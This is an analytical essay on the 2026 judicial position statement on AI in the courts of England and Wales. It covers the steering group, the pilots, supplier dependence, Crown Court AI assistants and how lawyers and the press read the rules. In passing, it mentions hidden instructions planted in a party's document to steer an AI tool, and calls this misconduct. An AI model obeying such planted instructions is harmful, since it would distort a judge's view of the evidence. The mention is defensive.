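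Scottish Legal News gives the fullest account of how a new AI tool would reach judges. If HMCTS wanted to offer family judges a tool that reads a case file and drafts a chronology, the tool would begin in a controlled pilot. The judiciary is starting with lower-risk applications. The steering group would assess legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before the tool could proceed, and it would provide a route for escalating concerns. The Judicial College, which trains judges, magistrates and tribunal members, would show judges how to use the tool. The judiciary would keep its approach under review.

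The chronology tool illustrates the five kinds of issue. A legal problem would arise if the tool recorded allegations as events that had happened, and an ethical one if it left out more from statements written in poor English than from others. Operationally, it has to handle the files courts hold, including crooked scans and handwritten notes. The security check would cover hidden instructions in a party's document, and the data protection check would cover what happens to a child's medical details afterwards.

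It isn't entirely clear whether this assessment comes before or after the pilot. A pilot on real family files puts children's details into the system, so it makes sense to do a short assessment beforehand and a full one once there are results. The group oversees development and testing as well as deployment, which suggests something like this.

The group has to assess new uses as well as new products. This suits a tool with one purpose but works badly for Copilot, because a judge can type any request into it. Birss found by experimenting that Copilot could spot contradictions in his draft judgments. Read literally, the new rule would have required him to ask the steering group first. The group is more likely to approve broad categories of use and let judges experiment within them.

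### Which arrangements are new

Much of this existed before October 2026. The judiciary already had a lead judge for AI, and the Judicial College will "continue" its training through in-person and online sessions, guidance and recorded materials. Sackman had told Parliament about the data protection assessment of Copilot a year earlier. According to Legal Futures' *Generative AI could be useful "secondary tool", judges told*, a "cross-jurisdictional judicial group" had also produced the December 2023 guidance, which the senior judges called the first step in a proposed suite of work.

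| Arrangement | Before the position statement | Under the position statement |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial leadership | A lead judge for AI, and a group of judges that wrote the first guidance | The lead judge chairs a central steering group |
| Pilots | Already running | A step before wider use |
| Assessment | A data protection impact assessment for Copilot | Legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues, for each new product or use |
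| Training | Provided by the Judicial College | Continues |
| Escalating concerns | A duty to report accidental disclosures | A route through the steering group for concerns about AI tools |
| Review | Two revisions of the Guidance in 2025 | Continuing review, with no reported timetable |

The steering group appears to be the main addition. Scottish Legal News writes that it "will oversee" AI tools, which suggests it was new or still being set up. It may have grown out of the 2023 group, but deciding whether a tool may be used is a much bigger job than writing advice. It is unclear whether Copilot and the in-house system, which the judiciary already considered secure in April 2026, must go through the new assessment.

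The Ministry of Justice has its own cross-departmental AI Steering Group, which oversees the department's work under the *AI action plan for justice* (2025). A Justice AI Unit led by its Chief AI Officer coordinates that work. The Ministry's method, "Scan, Pilot, Scale", is close to the judges' own sequence. A tool that the Ministry builds for judges presumably has to satisfy both steering groups. In practice, the Ministry can stop it by refusing funding, and the judges can stop it by refusing approval.

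### What the pilots tested

The pilots covered summarisation, transcription, redaction, writing in accessible language, building chronologies, document analysis, and administrative and leadership tasks. Rose reports that the pilots tested how reliable the tools were, how much human checking they needed, how they handled sensitive material and what safeguards they would need in operation.

"Document analysis" could cover tasks with very different levels of risk. Extracting dates from a contract is low-risk, but working out whether the contract supports the claimant's case is riskier and comes close to the reasoning that AI may not displace.

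The judiciary does not appear to have published any results from these pilots, including error rates, the number of judges who took part, or whether any tool failed. This is a serious omission, because Birss relies on the lessons of the pilots to justify the rules. Without the error rates, nobody outside the judiciary can tell whether the verification rule is stricter than it needs to be. The rule is plainly right if judges found a mistake in every fifth summary, but it might require too much checking if they found one in every thousand.

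The most detailed public information is about transcription. In July 2025 the Ministry was considering using AI to transcribe hearings in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, according to Legal Futures' *From dispute resolution to listing*. By June 2026 judges there were trialling a tool similar to Justice Transcribe, which the Ministry had developed for probation officers. The Justice AI Unit's *Our Work* describes early results as "reduced administrative burden and faster preparation of decisions". It gives no figures, and the unit is describing its own department's product.

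As well as transcribing, this tool turns evidence and arguments into structured case notes and summaries, and the unit presents the end of manual note-taking as a benefit. A judge who doesn't have to write can watch the witness more closely. But deciding what to write down is part of working out what matters, and the judge's own notes are an independent record that can expose mistakes in the transcript. Without them, the judge can check the transcript only against memory and the recording. A good pilot would compare how many transcript errors judges catch with and without their own notes.

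HMCTS has a separate study in the Crown Court, where contractors currently produce the transcripts. According to Local Government Lawyer's *HMCTS to pilot AI transcription service for court records*, the study will explore whether Justice Transcribe can meet the required accuracy standards while cutting time and cost. This is a better test than whether users feel less burdened, because the tool can fall short of a required standard.

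### Evidence from other public services

Most AI tools in the wider justice system also lack published results. Sargeant (2026) mapped 45 tools in or near the UK justice system in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research. Only seven of the 45 had a public evaluation. HMCTS had seven tools at various stages, and nobody had published an evaluation of how they changed court operations, the time cases take or the experience of the parties.

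The review does include evidence from related services. In a Home Office pilot, caseworkers with AI summaries of asylum interviews reviewed the transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. Technical specialists had first checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information. An asylum interview is a long personal account whose details may decide the case, so this is probably the closest published comparison to a judge using an AI summary of a witness statement. However, the saving seems to leave out the time the specialists spent checking, which a judge would have to do personally.

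The Department for Business and Trade tested Microsoft 365 Copilot with its staff in late 2024. Staff reported saving an average of 1.3 hours on each written document and 0.8 hours on summarising research. The department found no evidence that these savings made it more productive overall, and people in legal and policy roles found Copilot less suitable for their core work. The time savings come from a diary study to which only 32% of participants responded, and Copilot has improved since, so they are weak evidence of how much time judges would save now.

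Transcription has a mixed record. In a 2025 evaluation of a pilot at Hertfordshire Constabulary, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found that AI-written witness statements saved no time overall, because any time gained went on checking them for hallucinations and weak storytelling. Bruff and Groves interviewed 39 people in social care for a 2026 Ada Lovelace Institute study, which Sargeant discusses. Almost all the social workers saw benefits, but one tool had invented references to suicidal thoughts, and tools misheard people with accents or dialects. Accents are a particular concern in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, where many people speak in a second language or through an interpreter. A tool could have high average accuracy and still do badly for the people whose evidence the tribunal most needs to record correctly.

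### Why the supplier matters

Judges have never owned their buildings or computers. The Ministry of Justice pays for them, and HMCTS runs the courts as a partnership between the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible, and the senior judges. It is generally accepted that a judge can rule against the Home Office in a courtroom the government paid for.

Unlike a courtroom, an AI tool affects what the judge reads, because it can determine which three of thirty incidents appear in a summary. The problem is clear in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, where the Home Office is a party to nearly every appeal and another government department supplies the tool that writes up the hearing. If the Home Office caseworker also used an AI summary, government software could have condensed the same person's account twice, once before the refusal and again for the judge hearing the appeal.

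This can cause harm even if nobody has rigged either tool. If both tools tend to omit a hesitant qualification, the judge may take their agreement as confirmation. Testing each tool separately would not reveal this, and Sargeant makes the same general point about studies of single tools.

The Ministry can also influence judges through its funding decisions. It wants to reduce the backlog, so it is more likely to pay for a tool that helps judges finish decisions sooner than one that looks for flaws in them. AI may also raise expectations of how much work judges should do. Some social workers told Bruff and Groves that managers wanted longer and more detailed assessments after AI arrived, which used up the time saved. Judges could similarly be given more cases each day on the assumption that the software saves an hour, and a judge who insisted on reading everything would then look slow. There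 is no evidence that this has happened in the courts, but such pressure is a more realistic threat to judicial independence than a minister secretly altering an AI summary.

In the position statement, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary requires any use of AI for the judiciary to "safeguard judicial independence", and a judge chairs the group that decides whether a tool can proceed. The group is the stronger safeguard because it gives judges a way to refuse a tool. But judges can't get the tools they would have chosen just by refusing others, and the group has no reported budget. Officials need to be in the group to explain the technology, but if they can outvote the judges, having a judge as chair offers little protection.

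### The HMCTS plan

HMCTS wrote its own AI Adoption Plan before the position statement appeared, and intended to test it with judges and staff before publication, according to Family Law's *HMCTS sets out plans to accelerate responsible use of AI*. In a one-page summary dated April 2026, HMCTS (2026) listed four uses it was exploring: transcription, case summarisation, AI search and anonymisation. It promised to solve real problems, start small, support its staff and use AI responsibly. This is consistent with the judges' approach.

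The agency's wording on judicial decisions fits the position statement less well. In *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services*, a post on the agency's blog, O'Reilly (2026) wrote that AI may in future "assist with certain aspects of judicial decision-making" but will not replace the judge "in final determinations". A tool that decided which witness was more credible and left the judge to make the order would arguably be consistent with that wording, but it would breach the position statement, which also protects the reasoning and the assessment of evidence. O'Reilly probably didn't mean to leave that gap, and he added that safeguards would protect judicial independence. Still, anyone designing a tool for judges should work from the position statement.

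HMCTS appears to go further than the judges in letting people challenge AI output. One of its nine AI principles is "contestable", meaning that people should have accessible ways to challenge what an AI system produces. Scottish Legal News mentions a route for escalating concerns to the steering group but does not report who can use it. A judge who notices that a transcription tool keeps mishearing an accent clearly should be able to use the route. It would be useful if an interpreter or a party could too, since they are more likely to notice. HMCTS's principle is also currently hard to apply to judges' work, because a party can't contest an AI summary without knowing that it exists.

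### AI assistants in the Crown Court

The Ministry of Justice's most ambitious plan is for the Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases. On 9 June 2026 the Ministry announced that it would work with legal experts and AI developers to build AI legal assistants to help with "routine casework, including research and case analysis". Its *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* says that the assistants would first be tested in "highly controlled environments".

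Those two tasks closely match the two that the Guidance advises judges against, legal research and legal analysis. Whether they conflict with the Guidance depends partly on who will use the assistants. Scottish Legal News reported that judges would get them, but the Ministry referred only to "legal professionals and staff". The Guidance and the steering group's assessment both apply if the users are judges, but the Guidance does not apply to prosecution and defence lawyers. The position is less clear for court staff who use an assistant to prepare a case summary for a judge, but the position statement probably covers them because it includes tools used "on behalf of the judiciary".

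Even a specialist assistant that searched a legal database would need careful testing. Sargeant describes a study by Magesh and colleagues of three commercial legal research tools that worked this way. Two hallucinated on 17% of the questions and the third on 33%, a figure its owner, Thomson Reuters, disputed. Those tools date from 2024 and current models are much better, so the percentages are no guide to an assistant built now, but the kinds of mistake are more useful. The tools sometimes confused what a party had argued with what the court had decided, and sometimes cited overruled cases as good law. If a judge relied on an overruled case when directing a jury, this could lead to an appeal and a retrial, at which the victim would have to give evidence again.

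The plan also fits poorly with the judges' policy of starting with lower-risk work. The Ministry chose the Crown Court because of its backlog, but mistakes there can deprive people of their liberty. The developers could first test an assistant safely by giving it the papers from a hundred completed trials and comparing its research with what counsel and the judge found at the time. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, told New Law Journal that the pilot "must be thoroughly evaluated".

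The Ministry announced a second tool at the same time, which would identify cases ready for trial and group similar hearings together. Judges were already planning to use it. Deciding when a case is heard is a judicial function, even if it resembles administration, and the timing matters a great deal to a defendant in custody. The tool might classify a case with an unrepresented defendant and missing paperwork as unready every month. Judges will need to see which cases it repeatedly leaves out, as well as those it recommends.

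### Sargeant's criticisms and the judges' answers

Sargeant's main criticism is that evaluations "have not yet measured the outcomes that matter most" to the people the justice system serves, so even excellent figures on speed and accuracy would not answer it. She found no study of the effects on anyone whose case had been triaged, advised on or decided with the help of AI in a UK justice setting. The evaluations asked the people operating the tools instead.

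An asylum seeker in the transcription pilot might get a decision two weeks sooner but feel that a machine had done the listening. Or they might feel better heard because the judge looked at them instead of writing. The Justice AI Unit claims that appellants feel better heard, but its published results do not include their views. A short survey after hearings with and without the tool would cost little and would start to provide them.

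Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, a news report on the review, wrote that Sargeant had found evidence that ordinary people were not benefiting from AI. That is a stronger claim than the review makes. Sargeant accepts that a faster system in itself contributes to access to justice, and calls it an "open question" whether AI will advance or undermine the public's right to justice.

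The position statement does not really address this criticism. Birss promises evaluation and wants to maintain public confidence, but all four things the pilots tested concern the tools and how judges handle them. The steering group could correct this without changing the statement by treating the effect on parties as one of the ethical issues it must assess.

The judges have a better answer on human oversight. Sargeant points out that official policy treats it as the main safeguard, yet she found no UK evaluation of whether it works in practice. The judiciary's pilots tested how much checking the tools need, but that is only half of what she asks for, since it does not show whether a tired judge with a full list will do the checking. The results would still be some of the best evidence in the field if the judiciary published them.

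Her concern about private suppliers is harder to address. The type of model was disclosed for 13 of the 45 tools, and 11 of those relied on proprietary general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT family or Microsoft's Copilot. Outsiders can test how such a model behaves but cannot inspect its training data or internal workings. Sargeant thinks commercial availability is shaping the choice of tools more than evidence about what serves people best. Her description fits Copilot, which arrived on judges' devices in a routine software update.

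The conditions for approved tools protect the data that goes into Copilot, but they don't reduce dependence on Microsoft. Building tools in-house would reduce it, but judges would then rely more on the Ministry, and the in-house tool might well run on a commercial model anyway. Judges can't avoid both kinds of dependence, but they can limit the harm by keeping more than one approved tool, so that they could stop using any one of them without halting their work.

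Suppliers also change their products. Microsoft can replace the model behind Copilot, so a tool that performed well in a pilot in March may behave differently by October. It is unclear whether an update counts as a new product that the steering group must assess. The judiciary has promised to review its approach as technology develops, but has announced neither dates nor a commitment to publish its findings. Running the same few hundred test documents through each approved tool after every major update would make that promise more concrete.

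Someone other than the steering group should probably do the evaluation. Birss chairs the group, issued the statement and is an enthusiastic user of Copilot. The officials who might advise him work for the departments that supply the tools. Sargeant argues that internal evaluations can't easily avoid the risk of optimism bias, or the appearance of it. Independent trials are possible in this field. King's College London and its partners, for example, are running a randomised trial of an AI chatbot for housing advice, with results due in spring 2027. A court could test a transcription tool similarly by using it in a randomly chosen half of its hearings and having outside researchers compare the records and interview the parties.

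## How law firms and the legal press read the statement

Law firms wrote many client notes on the Guidance, but a search found no commentary on the position statement from Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer or any other firm. The detailed readings come from two legal news sites, which reported the statement within four days.

The firms' interests may partly explain this. By mid-August 2026, HSF Kramer's *Litigation Notes*, a blog for clients involved in disputes, had nine items tagged "artificial intelligence", the oldest from the previous November. Four were about privilege and two about the Civil Justice Council's work on court documents. The others covered disclosure, a copyright case and a quarter's legal developments. None had a headline about judges' own use of AI. Clients want to know what they have to do, and one who has pasted a privileged email into ChatGPT needs advice more urgently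 than one whose judge may have used Copilot. The Guidance covers how judges should treat AI-written material from lawyers and litigants, which firms could pass on to clients, but the position statement, as reported, contains nothing similar.

### The two news reports

Rose reported the statement for Legal Futures on 12 October 2026 under a headline about the "cautious but positive" approach. He began with Birss's view that AI has "potentially transformative implications for justice" and then gave the principle that it will support judges without replacing them. The article is partly about Birss, who was three weeks from becoming Master of the Rolls. It ended with his wish to keep civil justice accessible to individuals and small businesses, which came from his earlier remarks, not the statement. The statement's declared purposes are to support the administration of justice, safeguard judicial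 independence and maintain public confidence.

Scottish Legal News followed on 13 October and began by reporting that AI may support court work but not replace judicial decision-making. Its report is the more useful of the two for a lawyer because it covers more of the rules.

| Part of the position statement | Rose | Scottish Legal News |
|---|---|---|
| AI may not determine outcomes or displace reasoning, the assessment of evidence or discretion | Only the general principle of support without replacement | Reported in full |
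| The judge must review, verify and approve AI output | Quoted | Paraphrased |
| Approved tools and their three features | Reported | Reported |
| Pilots | Reported, with the claim that their lessons shaped the statement | Reported, with the detail that lower-risk uses came first |
| Steering group | Left out | Reported |
| Transparency and open justice | Mentioned in a quotation | Left out |
| Scope: a guide for senior judges working with HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice | Left out | Left out |
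| Link with the Guidance | The statement complements it | The statement builds on it |

Both reports left out the scope clause, which shows that the statement also sets the senior judges' terms for dealing with the government bodies that supply the technology. Without the clause, the statement looks like a rulebook for individual judges. The omission is understandable, since the rules on checking and approved tools do apply to individual judges, but the clause explains why a document about judging also covers pilots and communications.

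Neither writer said directly whether the policy had changed. In Rose's headline, the judiciary is "to take" a cautious but positive approach, which sounds new, though he never claimed that the old approach was different. Scottish Legal News came closer, writing that the statement builds on the Guidance. That is fair, because the statement applies mostly old principles through mostly new arrangements.

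Both reports opened with the older, general principle. EIN had told immigration lawyers a year earlier that AI should support, not replace, a judge's direct engagement with evidence. Scottish Legal News covered the newer parts, the rule on approved tools and the steering group, about halfway through. Rose mentioned the approved tools only near the end and left out the group. News reports often begin with the general principle because it needs no background, but anyone who stopped after two paragraphs of either report would have learned very little that was new.

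### How lawyers and journalists read the Guidance

The legal press was already giving prominence to the possible uses of AI when it covered the first edition of the guidance in 2023. Legal Futures put the phrase "potentially useful secondary tool" in its headline and opening sentence, and the risks in the next sentence. The Law Gazette began with Vos's view that judges should not rule out careful use of AI. Vos told it that the judiciary "must embrace the adoption of developing technologies", provided that judges used AI safely and responsibly.

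The general press went further. WebJosh's *Judges in England and Wales are given cautious approval to use AI*, a repost of a news report, had a headline about AI "in writing legal opinions". This overstated the guidance, which advised against using chatbots for legal analysis. The report also quoted Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, who thought AI might disrupt judging more slowly than other fields because people are especially keen to keep humans involved. He and other experts welcomed the guidance.

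Law firms emphasised different parts of the guidance. Lewis Silkin's *Guidance issued for judicial office holders on the use of AI* (2023), published the day after the first edition, mostly listed risks such as unverifiable answers and biased output. Air, Kamal and McWhirter, writing for DAC Beachcroft, focused more on what judges could do. They saw no reason why AI could not be a useful secondary tool "for research and preparation" if judges followed the guidance. They also found it interesting that judges would not have to disclose using generative AI "to reach a decision".

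This note was perceptive, because the lack of any general duty to disclose is still one of the most important facts for a litigator. But it went further than the text. The judiciary excused judges from describing their "research or preparatory work", which is narrower than reaching a decision, and it recommended AI for legal research only as a reminder of things the judge could verify. The position statement has since made clear that AI may not make decisions.

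In 2025 the coverage became more anxious in tone, and much of it was about the use of AI by people other than judges. New Law Journal concentrated on how judges could spot chatbot-written submissions and what they should ask litigants. Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI* put the warning about litigants' responsibility before the news of Copilot Chat. That order made sense for lawyers, because the warning affected their own cases. But Copilot Chat was arguably the bigger change, because judges could now put confidential papers into an AI tool.

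Capital Law's *AI Guidance provided for Judicial Office Holders* mentioned the new tool, Copilot Chat, but said it was meant to help with legal drafting. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary had not given it that purpose. In the April 2025 edition of the guidance, the section on Copilot Chat explained how to open it and why it was secure, and the closest item to legal drafting on the list of useful tasks was composing emails and memoranda. A client who read only the firm's note could reasonably have thought that judges were drafting orders or judgments with Copilot on official advice.

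Other notes were cautious. Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* reported that judges could use AI for summaries and administration, but that the Guidance warned them against using it for legal research or analysis. This is a good summary, though it omits the exception for reminding a judge of something they will recognise. Stephens Scown's *Updated judicial AI guidance* had the subtitle "transformation one prompt at a time", but it simply recommended verifying any research or citation that AI produced.

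Coverage of the October 2025 edition was much the same. *Judicial guidance on AI*, in Today's Family Lawyer, focused on hallucinations and accidental disclosure. UK Human Rights Blog (2025) was more balanced, describing the judiciary as urging risk management "without prohibiting tools outright". The blog soon added an update in which an AI expert passed on a criticism from the chatbot Claude that telling judges public chatbots remember every question was inaccurate and could make them too cautious. The criticism is partly right, because the guidance simplified its explanation, but the advice not to upload confidential papers to a public chatbot doesn't depend on that explanation.

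### Whether the emphasis moved from risk to adoption

Coverage went from qualified approval in 2023 to worry in 2025, probably because of that year's false citations, including those in *Ayinde*. In 2026 it discussed both adoption and limits.

Reports from the same outlet don't show a steady shift either. Legal Futures led with AI's usefulness in 2023 and its potential in 2026. Scottish Legal News moved the other way within a few months. It first reported, in its article on the Ministry's plans, that judges would get AI assistants to help prepare Crown Court cases, but in October it began with what AI may not do. These are only a few articles, and each mostly reflected the document it was reporting on.

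Rose had good grounds for leading on the positive approach, because the official language did move towards adoption. Since 2023 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary has introduced the Guidance as an account of the "key risks and issues" of AI, with suggestions for reducing them. The position statement instead begins with AI's potential to transform justice and only later turns to the duty to protect its integrity. Birss's comments changed in the same way. The comment from him that the Judiciary published when the October 2025 edition came out opened with that duty.

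Although the statement was described as "cautious but positive", it tightened the rules. Judges used to have to satisfy themselves that a tool was secure, and now they may use only tools the institution approves. They also have to verify every output, and AI may not take over four parts of judging. A headline saying that judges could no longer choose their own AI tools would have been less inviting but at least as accurate.

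The statement's friendlier tone is consistent with its additional rules, because wider adoption is the reason for them. A judiciary that left AI to a few curious judges could manage with general advice, but one that plans to offer it to thousands needs to control the tools. Reading the friendlier tone as giving individual judges more freedom is a mistake.

### Replacement, first permission and duties on litigants

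None of the coverage treats the position statement as replacing the Guidance. Rose and Scottish Legal News were right, since the official text links to the October 2025 edition and describes the two as complementary. Lawyers still need that edition for its advice on litigants, forged evidence and white text. Neither report mentions that the approved-tool rule is hard to reconcile with the Guidance's advice on public chatbots.

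A more likely mistake is to think that judges were first allowed to use AI in October 2026. Scottish Legal News wrote that the judiciary "will allow" AI to support court work, which a hurried reader could take as the end of a ban. But the rest of its report describes pilots already running and guidance going back to 2023, so there was no ban to end. In April 2026, New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reported that judges were using AI to help anonymise judgments.

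The first edition of the guidance, in 2023, told judges how to use tools they already had access to. The judiciary had not announced a ban before then, and Birss had already put a paragraph written by AI into a judgment, so even the "cautious approval" of 2023 was not really a first permission.

The two reports also do not suggest that the position statement binds litigants. The statement covers AI tools used by or on behalf of the judiciary. A litigant who files a chatbot's argument does not breach it, and a solicitor does not have to use a tool with UK data residency just because judges do. The Civil Justice Council's proposed declarations, which Legal Futures reported later in October, would affect parties if adopted.

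The confusion is more understandable with the Guidance. Capital Law listed "guidance on litigants' use of AI" among the changes of April 2025, which could sound like new duties for litigants. It correctly added that parties had always been responsible for the accuracy of what they filed. The only change was that the judiciary advised judges to remind parties of this responsibility.

Courts can deal with misuse by litigants under those older duties, without a position statement. Law360 reported an example that Mr Justice Mellor gave at a panel discussion with Birss. In 2024 he had ruled that Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, was not the inventor of bitcoin. Mellor thought it clear that Wright had relied on AI for a 700-page witness statement produced a week before the trial. He added that Wright's later grounds of appeal ran to 900 pages and cited many hallucinated cases.

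In *Updated guidance on AI for judicial office holders*, Burges Salmon expected the October 2025 edition to be instructive on how courts view AI more generally, or at least a starting point. This is a better way for litigators to use the edition. A lawyer can safely assume, for example, that a judge who has been told to check citations will expect the same of counsel. Such inferences are weaker for the position statement, because many of its rules concern procurement and internal oversight. For example, a judge's refusal to use an unapproved tool is not evidence that a law firm was careless to use it.

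### What a litigator can infer about the judge in a case

A litigator can assume that the judge has access to a secure version of Copilot, but can't tell from this whether the judge used it. Each judge decides whether to use it, and neither the judiciary nor the press reports on the statement give figures for how many judges use AI or how often. The most likely uses are those that judges have described publicly, such as anonymising a judgment or checking a finished draft for contradictions. In a tribunal running a transcription pilot, AI may also have produced the judge's notes.

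If the judge did use AI, the litigator can say that the judge should have used an approved tool with web access turned off, checked the output and made the decision personally. These rules do not prove that the judge followed them in a particular case. If a client asks whether the judge might have pasted her medical records into ChatGPT, the lawyer can tell her that the judge is not allowed to, and that the judiciary provides a private tool instead. The lawyer cannot say for certain how long that tool keeps the records or which officials could retrieve them.

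Smooth prose or a familiar pattern is also no reason to infer that AI wrote a judgment. Many judges wrote in numbered lists long before chatbots existed. Law360 reported that Birss was unaware of any judge using AI to write entire judgments. That is better evidence than a guess based on style, but it is weak evidence about any one case because he cannot know what every judge does.

Suppose the High Court sends the parties a draft judgment in a dispute over a factory pump. The draft records that the defendant's engineer "accepted that the pump was defective". The transcript shows she accepted only that it could have been defective if the maintenance log was wrong. The defendant's solicitor recognises the missing qualification as the kind that AI summaries tend to drop.

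The solicitor may be right about the cause, but people also drop qualifications, and the cause makes little difference to what happens next. The useful step is to send the judge the page and line of the transcript and ask for a correction. If the judge leaves the sentence in and the decision depends on it, the ground of appeal is that the evidence did not support the finding. An appeal based only on the claim that the judge must have used Copilot would probably fail, because judges are allowed to use Copilot and the solicitor cannot prove how the error arose.

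The solicitor could ask the judge whether AI had summarised the evidence. The reported rules don't forbid the question or oblige the judge to answer it. It would be worth asking only if there were concrete grounds, such as several errors of the same kind or a leftover prompt in the text, and even then the list of errors would matter more than the question.

An invented case in a draft judgment would be much stronger evidence of AI use, though a mistyped citation can look similar at first. The parties' lawyers should look up any authority that neither side cited. This matters even if the case is real, because it can be unfair for a judge to decide an important point on an authority that the parties had no chance to address. If the case doesn't exist, the judge can't blame AI for the citation. Birss told the panel that doing so would be "obviously ridiculous".

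Lawyers might also write differently because a judge may use an AI summary. It makes sense to keep each qualification in the same sentence as the claim it qualifies, and to give a page number for every disputed fact, so that a judge can quickly check a summary against the source. This helps judges who don't use AI just as much. Writing mainly for the AI would be a mistake, since the judge still has to read the document, and hiding instructions for the AI would be misconduct.

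Neither the Guidance nor the position statement helps a lawyer predict how a private arbitrator, a Scottish judge or a justice of the UK Supreme Court will use AI, so a lawyer appearing before one of them needs to look for separate rules.
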